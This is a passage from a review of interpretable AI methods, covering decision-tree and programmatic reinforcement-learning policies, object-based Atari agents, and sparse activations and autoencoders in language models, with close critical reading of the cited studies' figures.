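| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On most of the simpler tasks, the trees earn close to their teachers' reward. On HalfCheetah the tree earns 56 percent of its teacher's reward, and on Walker2d, another simulated robot, 46 percent. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves is the likely reason. The Walker2d tree's reward also varies much more, with a standard deviation of 1,061 points against the teacher's 401.

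The tree probably beat its teacher by 84 points on LunarLander because the teacher was poor. The teacher scored 149, well below the 200 that counts as solving the task. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better, which may also be true. With continuous actions, the teacher scored 262 and the tree scored 26 points lower. Tree size and training matter too, since the copied trees of Marton and colleagues did much worse on LunarLander.

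Ringer and Tokic tried three ways of pruning. One caps the depth of the tree, and another removes branches in which nearly all the training examples have the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, uses the policy's own behaviour:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree, and keep the change if the average reward stays above a minimum.
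4. If it doesn't, split the batch in half and test each half separately, so that only the essential nodes remain.
5. Merge any two neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing its behaviour.
6. Repeat until no more nodes can go.

The reward check in step 3 is necessary because a rarely visited node can be crucial. For example, a branch that rights a falling robot may run only once in an episode and still determine whether the episode continues.

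The minimum reward changes as pruning proceeds:

minimum = min(max(previous reward − Δ, Φ), Γ).

Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, Φ is the lowest reward allowed overall, and Γ is the original reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree scores 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160, which makes Γ 190. The first pruned tree has to score at least 190. If it scores 192, the next one needs only 182, and small losses can add up until the minimum reaches 160. If a tree happens to score 215, the next minimum is 190 instead of 205, because Γ caps the minimum so that a lucky result can't raise it further. The pseudocode in the paper combines the limits differently and would let the reward drift below Φ.

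Ringer and Tokic call their pruning rule a non-inferiority test, a term from medical trials. There, researchers accept a new treatment as non-inferior only if the confidence interval for its disadvantage rules out a loss larger than the allowed margin. The pruning rule compares averages without a confidence interval. On the continuous LunarLander task, the original tree's reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of about 95 points. Even an average over 100 episodes would have a standard error of 9.5 points, nearly as large as a 5 percent tolerance, so many pruning steps could be accepted or rejected by chance.

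Results from that task show how uneven the decline is:

| Leaves | Reward | Share of teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 | 63.9% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The 32-leaf tree has 3 percent as many leaves as the original and keeps 87 percent of its reward. It also scores 70 points more than the 121-leaf tree it was pruned from. Removing branches may have corrected some bad decisions, but part of the score may be luck, because it stands out in a long series of noisy results. Testing the selected tree on new episodes, as Kohler and colleagues did in their experiments, would help show how much was luck.

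Other tasks allow more pruning. On CartPole, the method cut a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its reward. Pruning an Acrobot tree sometimes raised its reward above the original level. On most tasks, reward declines gradually as pruning shrinks the tree, then drops sharply below a certain size.

A different form of tree can save more space than pruning. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) used oblique trees, in which each condition tests a weighted sum of several inputs. It put a linear formula at each leaf and merged neighbouring regions whose formulas were similar. On MountainCar with continuous actions, two rules earned the same reward as the original network. Across nine control tasks, its models performed at least as well as ordinary trees, some of which kept less than 75 percent of the network's reward. Its models were also much smaller on every task except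 HalfCheetah, where the ordinary tree performed substantially worse. But the older user studies found weighted sums harder to understand than a single threshold.

### Tests with people

Human studies are needed to tell whether small trees and fast programs are easier for people to understand, and two recent ones used policies. The study in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) had 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning. *ReShap*, which shares two authors with that paper, had 50 participants. Both studies used one decision tree for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Participants received a tree and the input values for four game states, and had to work out the tree's action in each state. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

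One question in *ReShap* gives feature 12 as 6,892.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 2 as 6,187.5. In the tree Qian and Zhao describe, the participant checks in turn whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, feature 4 is at most 2,304.7 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.6. All three are, which leads to action 7. The participant only has to compare three pairs of numbers, and can do so perfectly without learning anything about the game. The features are outputs of a neural network that processes the screen, and nobody knows what they represent. Qian and Zhao acknowledge this as a limitation.

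Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding, and Qian and colleagues conclude that theirs preserves comprehensibility and trust. The later paper charts its answers, response times and ratings but does not state an average accuracy. Neither comprehension test included a second model, so neither can show that the tree is easier to follow than another model. High trust would also be hard to interpret, because people who can read a model may still overlook its errors, as in the apartment-price experiments.

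The tree in the *ReShap* questions also doesn't appear to be the one whose performance the paper reports. The paper's Ms. Pac-Man tree first checks feature 13, but none of the four questions includes a value for it, and the values they do include fit the tree from the earlier paper. *ReShap* also shows its trees cut to a depth of three for legibility but reports the reward of the full trees. The Ms. Pac-Man trees that match the PPO and DQN teachers almost exactly are therefore larger than the ones shown.

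Samples of 30 or 50 people are large enough to show whether most trained readers can follow a small tree. If 27 of 30 participants answered a question correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 74 to 97 percent. If 45 of 50 did, it would be about 79 to 96 percent. More participants would narrow these intervals but would not provide evidence about other trees, other games or untrained readers.

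Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models, rather than people, rate the readability of each policy on 15 questions. All six rated the oblique rules more readable than ordinary trees on seven of the nine tasks, and they split evenly on the other two. This is the opposite of what the older user studies found for trees and formulas, perhaps because the ordinary trees were so much larger. Long formulas may also be easier for a language model to read than for a person. The researchers leave surveying people and checking the models' ratings against human judgement to future work.

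A proper test of inference time and file size as measures of readability would give people many policies of different forms and sizes, and check whether people's response times and errors rise with each measure. The Ms. Pac-Man studies tested only one tree, so they can't show whether this happens.

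## Policies written as programs or built on named objects

Researchers tested most of the readable policies described so far under the conditions in which the policies or their teachers had trained. In use, a policy will also meet conditions it did not train on, and a readable policy that performs worse on the training task may perform better under those new conditions. Experiments on simulated car racing and Atari games tested this possibility.

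### A racing program and its neural teacher

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for short programs that could drive a car in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering.

Their programs switch between PID controllers, which engineers have long used to hold a reading at a target. A PID controller adds three terms, based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the reading. One program that the search found for acceleration works as follows:

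- If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the target engine speed is 0.44. Otherwise it is 0.40.
- Acceleration = 3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed).

At a steady engine speed of 0.42, the program outputs 0.08 on the centre line and −0.08 elsewhere, so the car speeds up in the middle of the track and eases off when it drifts away from the centre. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors.

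The search method, neurally directed program search (NDPS), uses a network as a teacher:

1. Train a neural network on one track by reinforcement learning, and record a lap.
2. Generate short programs, fit their numbers so that they act like the network, and race them. Keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Race with the current program, and record what the network would have done in each situation, as DAgger does.
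4. Try programs with a similar structure, and move to the one closest to the network on all the records.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

The programs must also fit a "sketch", a grammar the researchers wrote by hand. It allows only PID controllers and if-statements that choose between them. Without the sketch, twelve hours of search produced no program that could complete a lap. Leaving out step 3 had the same result.

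On the training tracks, the programs were slower than their teacher networks. On CG-Speedway-1, the network's lap took 54.3 seconds and the program's took 61.6, which is 13 percent longer. On Aalborg, a harder track, the times were 109.7 and 158.9 seconds, or 45 percent longer. The programs' average reward per step was only 3 percent lower than the networks' on CG-Speedway-1 and 23 percent lower on Aalborg.

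On four tracks that neither had trained on, the program finished every time and the network crashed every time. The program was also less affected by faulty sensors. When its two sensors returned blank readings half the time on CG-Speedway-1, it covered 1,976 metres before crashing, while the network covered 21.

### Improving the teacher and the program in turn

A fixed teacher may drive in a way that no short program can copy. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore kept the teacher close to the program. Their method, PROPEL, works in a loop:

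1. Start with a program, in this case a simple PID controller written by hand.
2. Add a correction from a neural network, so that the action is (program's action) + λ × (network's action), where λ is small. Train the network by reinforcement learning and leave the program fixed.
3. Search for the program that best imitates this sum. The researchers call this step projection, because it brings the improved policy back into the set of allowed programs.
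4. Return to step 2 with the new program.

They trained 25 policies of each kind on each of five tracks. The table gives the median lap time in seconds and, in brackets, the share of policies that crashed. A dash means more than half crashed.

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.8 (24%) | 89.7 (28%) | 101.1 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
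| Program, NDPS | 108.3 (24%) | 126.8 (28%) | 163.3 (40%) | – (68%) | – (92%) |
| Program, PROPEL | 93.7 (4%) | 119.2 (4%) | 147.3 (12%) | 124.6 (16%) | 256.6 (16%) |
| Decision tree, PROPEL | 78.3 (4%) | 79.4 (4%) | 109.8 (16%) | 118.8 (24%) | 236.0 (36%) |
| Hand-written controller | 312.9 (0%) | 322.6 (0%) | 244.2 (0%) | 340.3 (0%) | 402.9 (0%) |

On G-Track, PROPEL's programs close about half of the time gap between NDPS's programs and the network. The two methods use similar languages, so that half of the gap probably came from how NDPS trains its programs rather than from what the programs can express. PROPEL's programs are still 19, 33 and 46 percent slower than the networks on the first three tracks.

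The real difference in speed is probably larger, because a crash counts as an infinitely long lap in the median. On Aalborg, 10 of the 25 networks crashed, so the network's median is the 13th-fastest time among only 15 finishers, while the program's is the 13th-fastest among 22.

The lower crash rates come partly from PROPEL's starting point, not only from the program form. PROPEL started from a controller that never crashed, while the networks were trained from scratch. When PROPEL started from trained networks instead, the resulting policies failed on several tracks.

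They also raced each policy on the four tracks it hadn't trained on, which gives 20 pairs of training and test tracks. At least half of the programs finished in 10 of these pairs, and at least half of the networks finished in 2. The networks were faster in both of those 2 pairs, with a time of 91 seconds against the programs' 201 in one of them.

### Were the networks only driving too fast?

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs survived on new tracks because they were slow, not because they were programs. They tested this by changing the networks' reward, which at each step is

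β × v cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|,

where v is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1. A car on the centre line then gains by going faster whenever it points within 45 degrees of the track's direction. With β = 0.5, the limit is about 27 degrees, so the network has more reason to slow down when it is badly lined up.

The table compares networks trained with this cautious reward to the 2018 results. The last column includes only the cautious networks that learned to complete their training track.

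| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 13 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 4 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

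Networks can therefore generalise in TORCS, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks. But the generalisation figures exclude the networks that never learned to complete a lap, which were 17 of the 30 trained on CG-Speedway-1 and 11 of the 15 trained on Aalborg. The four remaining Aalborg networks all generalised, but a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40 percent.

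Speed doesn't seem to fully explain generalisation either. Verma and colleagues found that PROPEL's decision trees lapped about as fast as the networks but generalised better, though not as well as the slower programs. The trees had the advantage of the hand-written starting point, so this is only weak evidence that the form of the policy matters.

Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined two other tasks on which programs had seemed to generalise better. In Karel, a robot moves around a grid. Researchers train it on small grids and test it on 100 by 100 grids. Earlier networks had received the whole grid as input, while the programs could check only the robot's immediate surroundings. The new networks received the same local information as the programs, plus the robot's last action. The table gives average scores on the large grids (1 is perfect).

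| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Network, local view and last action | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With the same inputs, the networks match or beat the programs on every task. A rule such as "keep the wall on your right" works in a maze of any size, and a network is more likely to learn that rule if it can't see the rest of the maze. The last action shows whether the robot is going up or down the stairs, which look the same from nearby in both cases. Earlier networks with a local view and a more complex memory had done badly, so the simpler design probably helped too.

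The other task is to drive out of a parking space, which is tighter in the test than in training. The programs kept part of their advantage here, as their average success rate fell only from 26 percent in training to 16 percent in the test. The networks' rate fell from 86 to 18 percent, which was still slightly higher than the programs'. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. That difference could be due to chance, because if each network also had a one-in-fifteen chance of a perfect score, there would be about a 36 percent chance that none of the 15 achieved one.

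Rajabpour and colleagues argue that tests should instead use problems that need a data structure networks struggle to learn, such as a queue. Their example is a maze with few walls. A language model wrote and revised Python programs until one solved the maze at any size, while networks averaged 0.09 out of 1 even on the small version. However, that program reads the positions of the goal and every wall and plans the whole route before moving, although the researchers say the agent senses only the cells around it. The program's advantage may therefore come partly from unequal inputs, the same fault the researchers found in the earlier Karel comparison.

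### Atari agents that use named objects

TORCS supplies its sensor readings with names such as engine speed and track position. An Atari game supplies only an image. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots that turn the image into named quantities before they choose an action:

1. An object detector lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
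2. Functions written by people compute relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns to play from these numbers by reinforcement learning.
4. VIPER copies the network into a decision tree.

A person can also guide a SCoBot by removing objects, properties, relations or actions that seem irrelevant, or by adding rewards. The table shows average scores over three training runs for six of the nine games.

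| Game | Random play | Network, pixels | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
| Freeway | 0 | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |

The SCoBots match or beat the pixel networks on most of these games, but the pixel networks were weak. On an older version of the games, which doesn't randomly repeat actions, the same kind of network scored 10,433 on Asterix and 13,297 on Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues give no SCoBot scores for that version, so it is unclear whether SCoBots would match stronger networks.

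The guided scores also reflect two changes, named objects and an extra reward. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns more points than climbing to the top to rescue the baby kangaroo, so unguided agents stay at the bottom and punch. The guided agent was also rewarded for progress towards the baby, and completed the level. The pixel network didn't get this reward, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of named objects alone.

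### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

When the researchers read the unguided SCoBot's decision tree for Pong, they found that it positioned its paddle mainly by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. Its score of 17.2 out of a possible 21 did not reveal this problem. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a slight delay, and in 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

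To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing as before. The scores of both the SCoBot and the pixel network fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's choice, had not exposed the flaw. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible but doesn't show how the network uses each one.

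Return on the original game could not reveal the flaw, however many games the agent played. In almost all the states that the game produces, the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height, so an agent that follows the paddle makes nearly the same moves and earns nearly the same score as one that follows the ball. Its fidelity to a good player would be high for the same reason. A tester can tell the two policies apart only by changing the game so that the ball and the paddle separate, and has to suspect the problem to think of making that change. Reading the tree raised that suspicion and led to the discovery of the same flaw in a network that nobody could read.

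The correction was to remove the opponent from the list of objects and train again. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. It scored 17.5 on the original game, compared with 17.2 before, a difference well within the variation between runs. The correction therefore did not measurably reduce the return, but it required a person who could read the tree and knew that Pong can be played without watching the opponent.

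Removing inputs can lower an agent's score. In Boxing, the guided agent scored 69.0 and the unguided one 97.1. The researchers had removed the boxers' previous positions, among other things, from the guided agent's inputs, which may have made it harder for the agent to tell how the boxers were moving.

### Later systems

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduces INTERPRETER, a system designed to avoid hand-written relations. It copies a teacher network into a tree whose comparisons can use the difference between any two inputs, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle, and then rewrites the tree as an editable Python program. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on 6 of 8 Atari games. On the simulated robots, they matched the teacher on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed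 on Walker2d and Hopper. Trees that compared only single inputs scored far below the teachers on Atari, so performance depends heavily on having the right quantities to compare.

*BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) evolves ordered lists of rules without a teacher, using random changes and selection with a penalty for complexity. The policy takes the action of the first rule whose conditions all hold. Its reported results on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot are comparable to those of deep reinforcement learning. Small trees already do well on these tasks, so the results add little evidence about harder ones. People also supply part of the solution, since the thresholds in the rules come from a list fixed in advance.

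### Who pays for the symbols

The SCoBots and INTERPRETER scores don't include performance lost to errors in detecting objects, because both systems used OCAtari, a tool that reads the objects' positions almost perfectly from the game's memory. A robot with a camera can't get positions this way. Delfosse and colleagues tried to account for this by hiding 5 percent of the objects at random and shifting the rest by a few pixels. Only the Kangaroo scores fell noticeably, but the agents in this test used the neural network from step 3, not the readable tree.

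Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024) measured the cost more directly in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. They trained a neural network to find the objects in the image and replaced the decision tree with a set of if-then rules. The table gives the best average score from four settings.

| Policy | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Network, pixels | 16.4 | 90.3 |
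| Rules, objects from memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, objects from the learned detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |

The rules appear to lose almost no performance when they use objects from memory. With the learned detector, they keep 95 percent of the pixel network's advantage over random play in Pong, but only 57 percent in Boxing. The Pong result is fragile, because the other three settings with the detector all scored below zero. Each average comes from only five episodes, and picking the best of four settings favours the rules.

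Human labour is harder to express in points. In TORCS, developers had to supply the sketch and the starting controller. In the SCoBots, they had to supply the relations and choose what to remove, and that choice also affected computing time. Guided SCoBots trained for an average of 7 hours 35 minutes, compared with 10 hours 47 minutes for pixel networks and 12 hours 27 minutes for unguided SCoBots. A developer can reuse a detector or a vocabulary for many policies in the same game, but has to repeat the work for each new domain.

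A learned detector also puts an unreadable network back into the policy. In the skiing game, Grandien and colleagues' detector labelled many trees as the player. A rule that steers right when the player is too far left of a flag would still look sensible to a reader, even if the detector had mistaken a tree for the player.

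## Language models with sparse activations

In Atari and TORCS, developers could build policies on quantities that already had names, such as the height of the ball or the speed of the engine. Nobody has a comparable list for language. A language model's own neurons, each of which computes a single number, are the natural candidates, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such mixed responses make it harder for a researcher to read off what the model has recognised in a sentence than if one neuron fired only on dates and another only on legal terms.

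These neurons are in the feedforward layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feedforward layers process each token separately.

### More features than neurons

The leading explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than a network has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but stored more of them, as overlapping directions, when each was usually absent.

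Suppose the five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, then reading the two stored numbers along each direction gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present with a value of 1, each gives a reading of only 0.19, so the network sets both to zero. Feature 2, which is absent, gives a reading of 0.62 and stays positive. This interference does little harm when features are rare. If each of the five appears 5 percent of the time, two or more coincide in about 2 percent of cases, compared with 81 percent if each appears half the time.

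Most features of language are rare. For example, few sentences mention Denmark or contain computer code. A small network can therefore approximate a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron and very few neurons fire at once. Researchers who want interpretable neurons can try to train something closer to that larger network by limiting how many neurons fire at once. The network then can't spread a feature thinly across many neurons, and a neuron that responds weakly to everything seldom fires.

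### Softmax linear units

Anthropic tried this in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, which determines how strongly a neuron fires given its input. The usual function treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where x is the list of inputs to the neurons. For inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1), the outputs are about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02), so the two strong neurons almost silence the weak ones. SoLU also penalises a signal that is spread out. The lists (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) are equally long as vectors, but SoLU turns the first into roughly (3.79, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The concentrated signal keeps 95 percent of its length and the spread-out one only 25 percent.

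SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but each model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller. The performance loss was greater in larger models.

The researchers then followed SoLU with layer normalisation, which rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size. This removed the loss in performance. SoLU models with normalisation, tested at up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. The two kinds of model also did about equally well on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia. Training slowed by less than 1 percent.

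Three of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary ones, without knowing which kind of model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages on which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of neurons were interpretable with SoLU, compared with about 35 percent in the ordinary models.

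In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent, a difference of five neurons out of 60 that could be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the neurons of a large model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. The normalisation may account for some of the gain in smaller models, because a 16-layer model with the normalisation but not SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

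### Features that the normalisation lets through

Elhage and colleagues added layer normalisation after SoLU to improve training, but later suspected that it worked partly by allowing superposition again. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation, so their overall size no longer matters. For example, it turns both (4, 2, 0, 2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2) into (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). A spread-out signal that SoLU has shrunk can therefore return to full size before it reaches the next part of the network, as long as the layer contains no strong signal at the same time.

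One of the researchers looked for such signals in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted that description. Among passages that activated the neuron weakly, those that didn't fit were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The test was informal and he knew which condition each passage came from, but the difference was large.

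The 60 percent figure is for strong firings before the normalisation, but the rest of the network uses the values after it. The matched loss depends on everything the network computes, including any features hidden in weak firings. Elhage and colleagues warn that someone looking only at the SoLU activations could miss these features and wrongly think they understood every feature. The hidden features may even be harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model.

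They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them find features they could not find before, such as separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. After publication, though, they lost confidence in their measure of interpretability. A neuron may have one meaning when it fires most strongly and others when it fires weakly, especially if the network's design encourages strong firings to have a single meaning.

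### What one meaning per neuron should cost

The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more useful features than they have neurons. If so, a network of the same size with one meaning per neuron has to leave some features out, which should raise its loss. If a redesigned network keeps the same size and loss, its features probably still overlap, but in a way that is harder to detect. Adding neurons would help, but there might never be enough of them, because each finer distinction the network represents lowers its loss a little.

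The SoLU results fit this argument. Performance fell when the design discouraged superposition and recovered when the normalisation made superposition possible again. The recovery is weaker evidence, because the normalisation may also have improved training for other reasons.

*Training for Interpretability*, an informal essay, describes a small experiment comparing models of the same size, about 30 million parameters, trained on a collection of simple children's stories called TinyStories. The most successful constraint was TopK, which keeps the most active neurons in each layer and sets the rest to zero. With only 10 percent of neurons active, perplexity rose from 19.8 to 20.5, and a measure of how many kinds of context each neuron responds to fell by about 30 percent. Of 20 neurons inspected by hand in each model, 9 had a single clear meaning in the TopK model, compared with 5 in the ordinary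 model.

About 35 percent of the TopK model's neurons never fired on the test text. Part of the rise in perplexity may therefore reflect poor training, since a better method might have used those neurons. The results also depended on the constraint. A penalty on the total amount of firing raised perplexity by 3 points and made neurons only about 5 percent more specific. A penalty on correlations between neurons raised perplexity by 1.5 points and made them 15 percent less specific, because two neurons can be uncorrelated while each responds to its own mixture of unrelated things.

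### Buying readability with more neurons

Under this argument, a larger network could be both readable and accurate. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this in *Sparse Transformer* with 35 five-layer models trained on TinyStories, varying the width of the feedforward layers and the number of neurons that could fire. In their main model, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer fire at each token.

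The interpretability scores come from a language model, which generated a description of each neuron from passages on which the neuron fired strongly. Using only that description, the model then predicted whether the neuron fired on each of 20 new passages, half of which made it fire. Guessing would score 0.5. The table gives average scores over 100 neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on firing | Interpretability score |
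|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The sparse model's score is about 3.5 times as far above the guessing level as that of the ordinary model with the same loss. Most of the gain comes from sparsity, since the ordinary model of the same width scores only slightly better than the narrow one. TopK sets the neurons it doesn't select to exactly zero, so they can't encode features through weak activations, as they may in SoLU. Korznikov and colleagues also traced individual predictions to a few neurons. For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to recover 95 percent of the original probability of the next word, "eat". The median was 12 neurons over a further set of prompts.

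The price is eight times as many feedforward neurons for the same loss. The sparse network also has to compute the input to all 8,192 neurons to find the eight largest, so its feedforward layers need about four times as many multiplications as the ordinary model's. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise a smaller figure. They fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the width of the feedforward layers as a multiple of 256 and K is the number of neurons that fire. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 takes only 2.3 times the width. But a model with 64 active neurons is already sparse, so 2.3 is the price of making it sparser, and the comparison with an ordinary model gives a factor of eight.

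To test directly for superposition, Korznikov and colleagues distilled one of the wide model's sparse layers into an ordinary layer with an eighth as many neurons. The smaller layer was much harder to interpret, because each of its neurons drew most of its activity from about 150 neurons in the original. One neuron in the smaller layer combined original neurons involved in predicting body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon".

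*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) presents a design that avoids most of the extra calculation. It uses expert layers, which send each token to a few parts of the network, and shrinks each part to a single neuron. A small gating network chooses which neurons to compute. It builds each choice from two shorter lists, so selecting among a million neurons takes only 2,000 scores. In models of up to 4 billion parameters, this design lowered perplexity at equal training compute.

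Sparsity can therefore reduce the loss for a given amount of compute, though the models have many more parameters and need more memory. This result doesn't contradict the argument about superposition, which concerns networks of a fixed size. It also doesn't show that a model can be made readable without losing performance, because Schug studied interpretability only in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, without an ordinary model for comparison. In that model, the set of neurons active for the name "Max" closely resembled the sets for other names, but the sets most similar to the one for "wore" had no apparent connection to it in meaning.

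Anthropic's researchers had given up on built-in sparsity by 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that single neurons still had several meanings. They explained this with a model that has four equally common features, each of which determines the next token, and one neuron that can only fire or stay silent.

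- If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model is certain when A is present and otherwise guesses among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training favours neurons with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would give every neuron in a language model a single meaning. A score of 0.866 doesn't refute this, because it is an average and is below a perfect score. Making a model wider should reduce the pressure to combine features, but children's stories contain far fewer features than the text used to train a commercial model. Nobody has shown how wide a commercial model would need to be.

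### Sparse copies added after training

The alternative is to train the language model as usual and then train a sparse copy of part of it. This leaves the model that people use unchanged, whereas a built-in sparsity constraint makes it weaker or larger. However, the copy takes additional compute to train and may not capture all of the original computation.

The simplest copy is a sparse autoencoder:

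1. Run the language model on ordinary text and record its activations at one point in the network, which gives a list of numbers x for each token.
2. Multiply x by a matrix to get a much longer list, with one entry for each feature the autoencoder can represent. Keep only the few largest entries and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply this sparse list by a second matrix to get an approximation of x.
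4. Adjust both matrices to reduce the squared difference between x and the approximation.

Researchers can then name a feature by reading the text on which it is active. To measure what the autoencoder misses, they run the language model again with the autoencoder's approximation in place of x. Later layers receive only what the autoencoder preserved, so the increase in loss reflects how important the missing information was.

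In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4's loss was that expected of a model trained with 10 percent of its pretraining compute. They made the replacement at only one point, but it was in the residual stream, the running total through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

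The same autoencoder scores 98.2 percent on an older measure, which compares the rise in loss it causes with the rise from setting all the activations to zero, which ruins the model. For example, if the intact model had a loss of 2.0 and the ruined one 12.0, a score of 98.2 percent would mean a loss of 2.18 with the autoencoder. The increase of 0.18 is small compared with 10, but a developer might need several times the compute to reduce a large model's loss by that much. Gao and colleagues prefer the compute figure for this reason.

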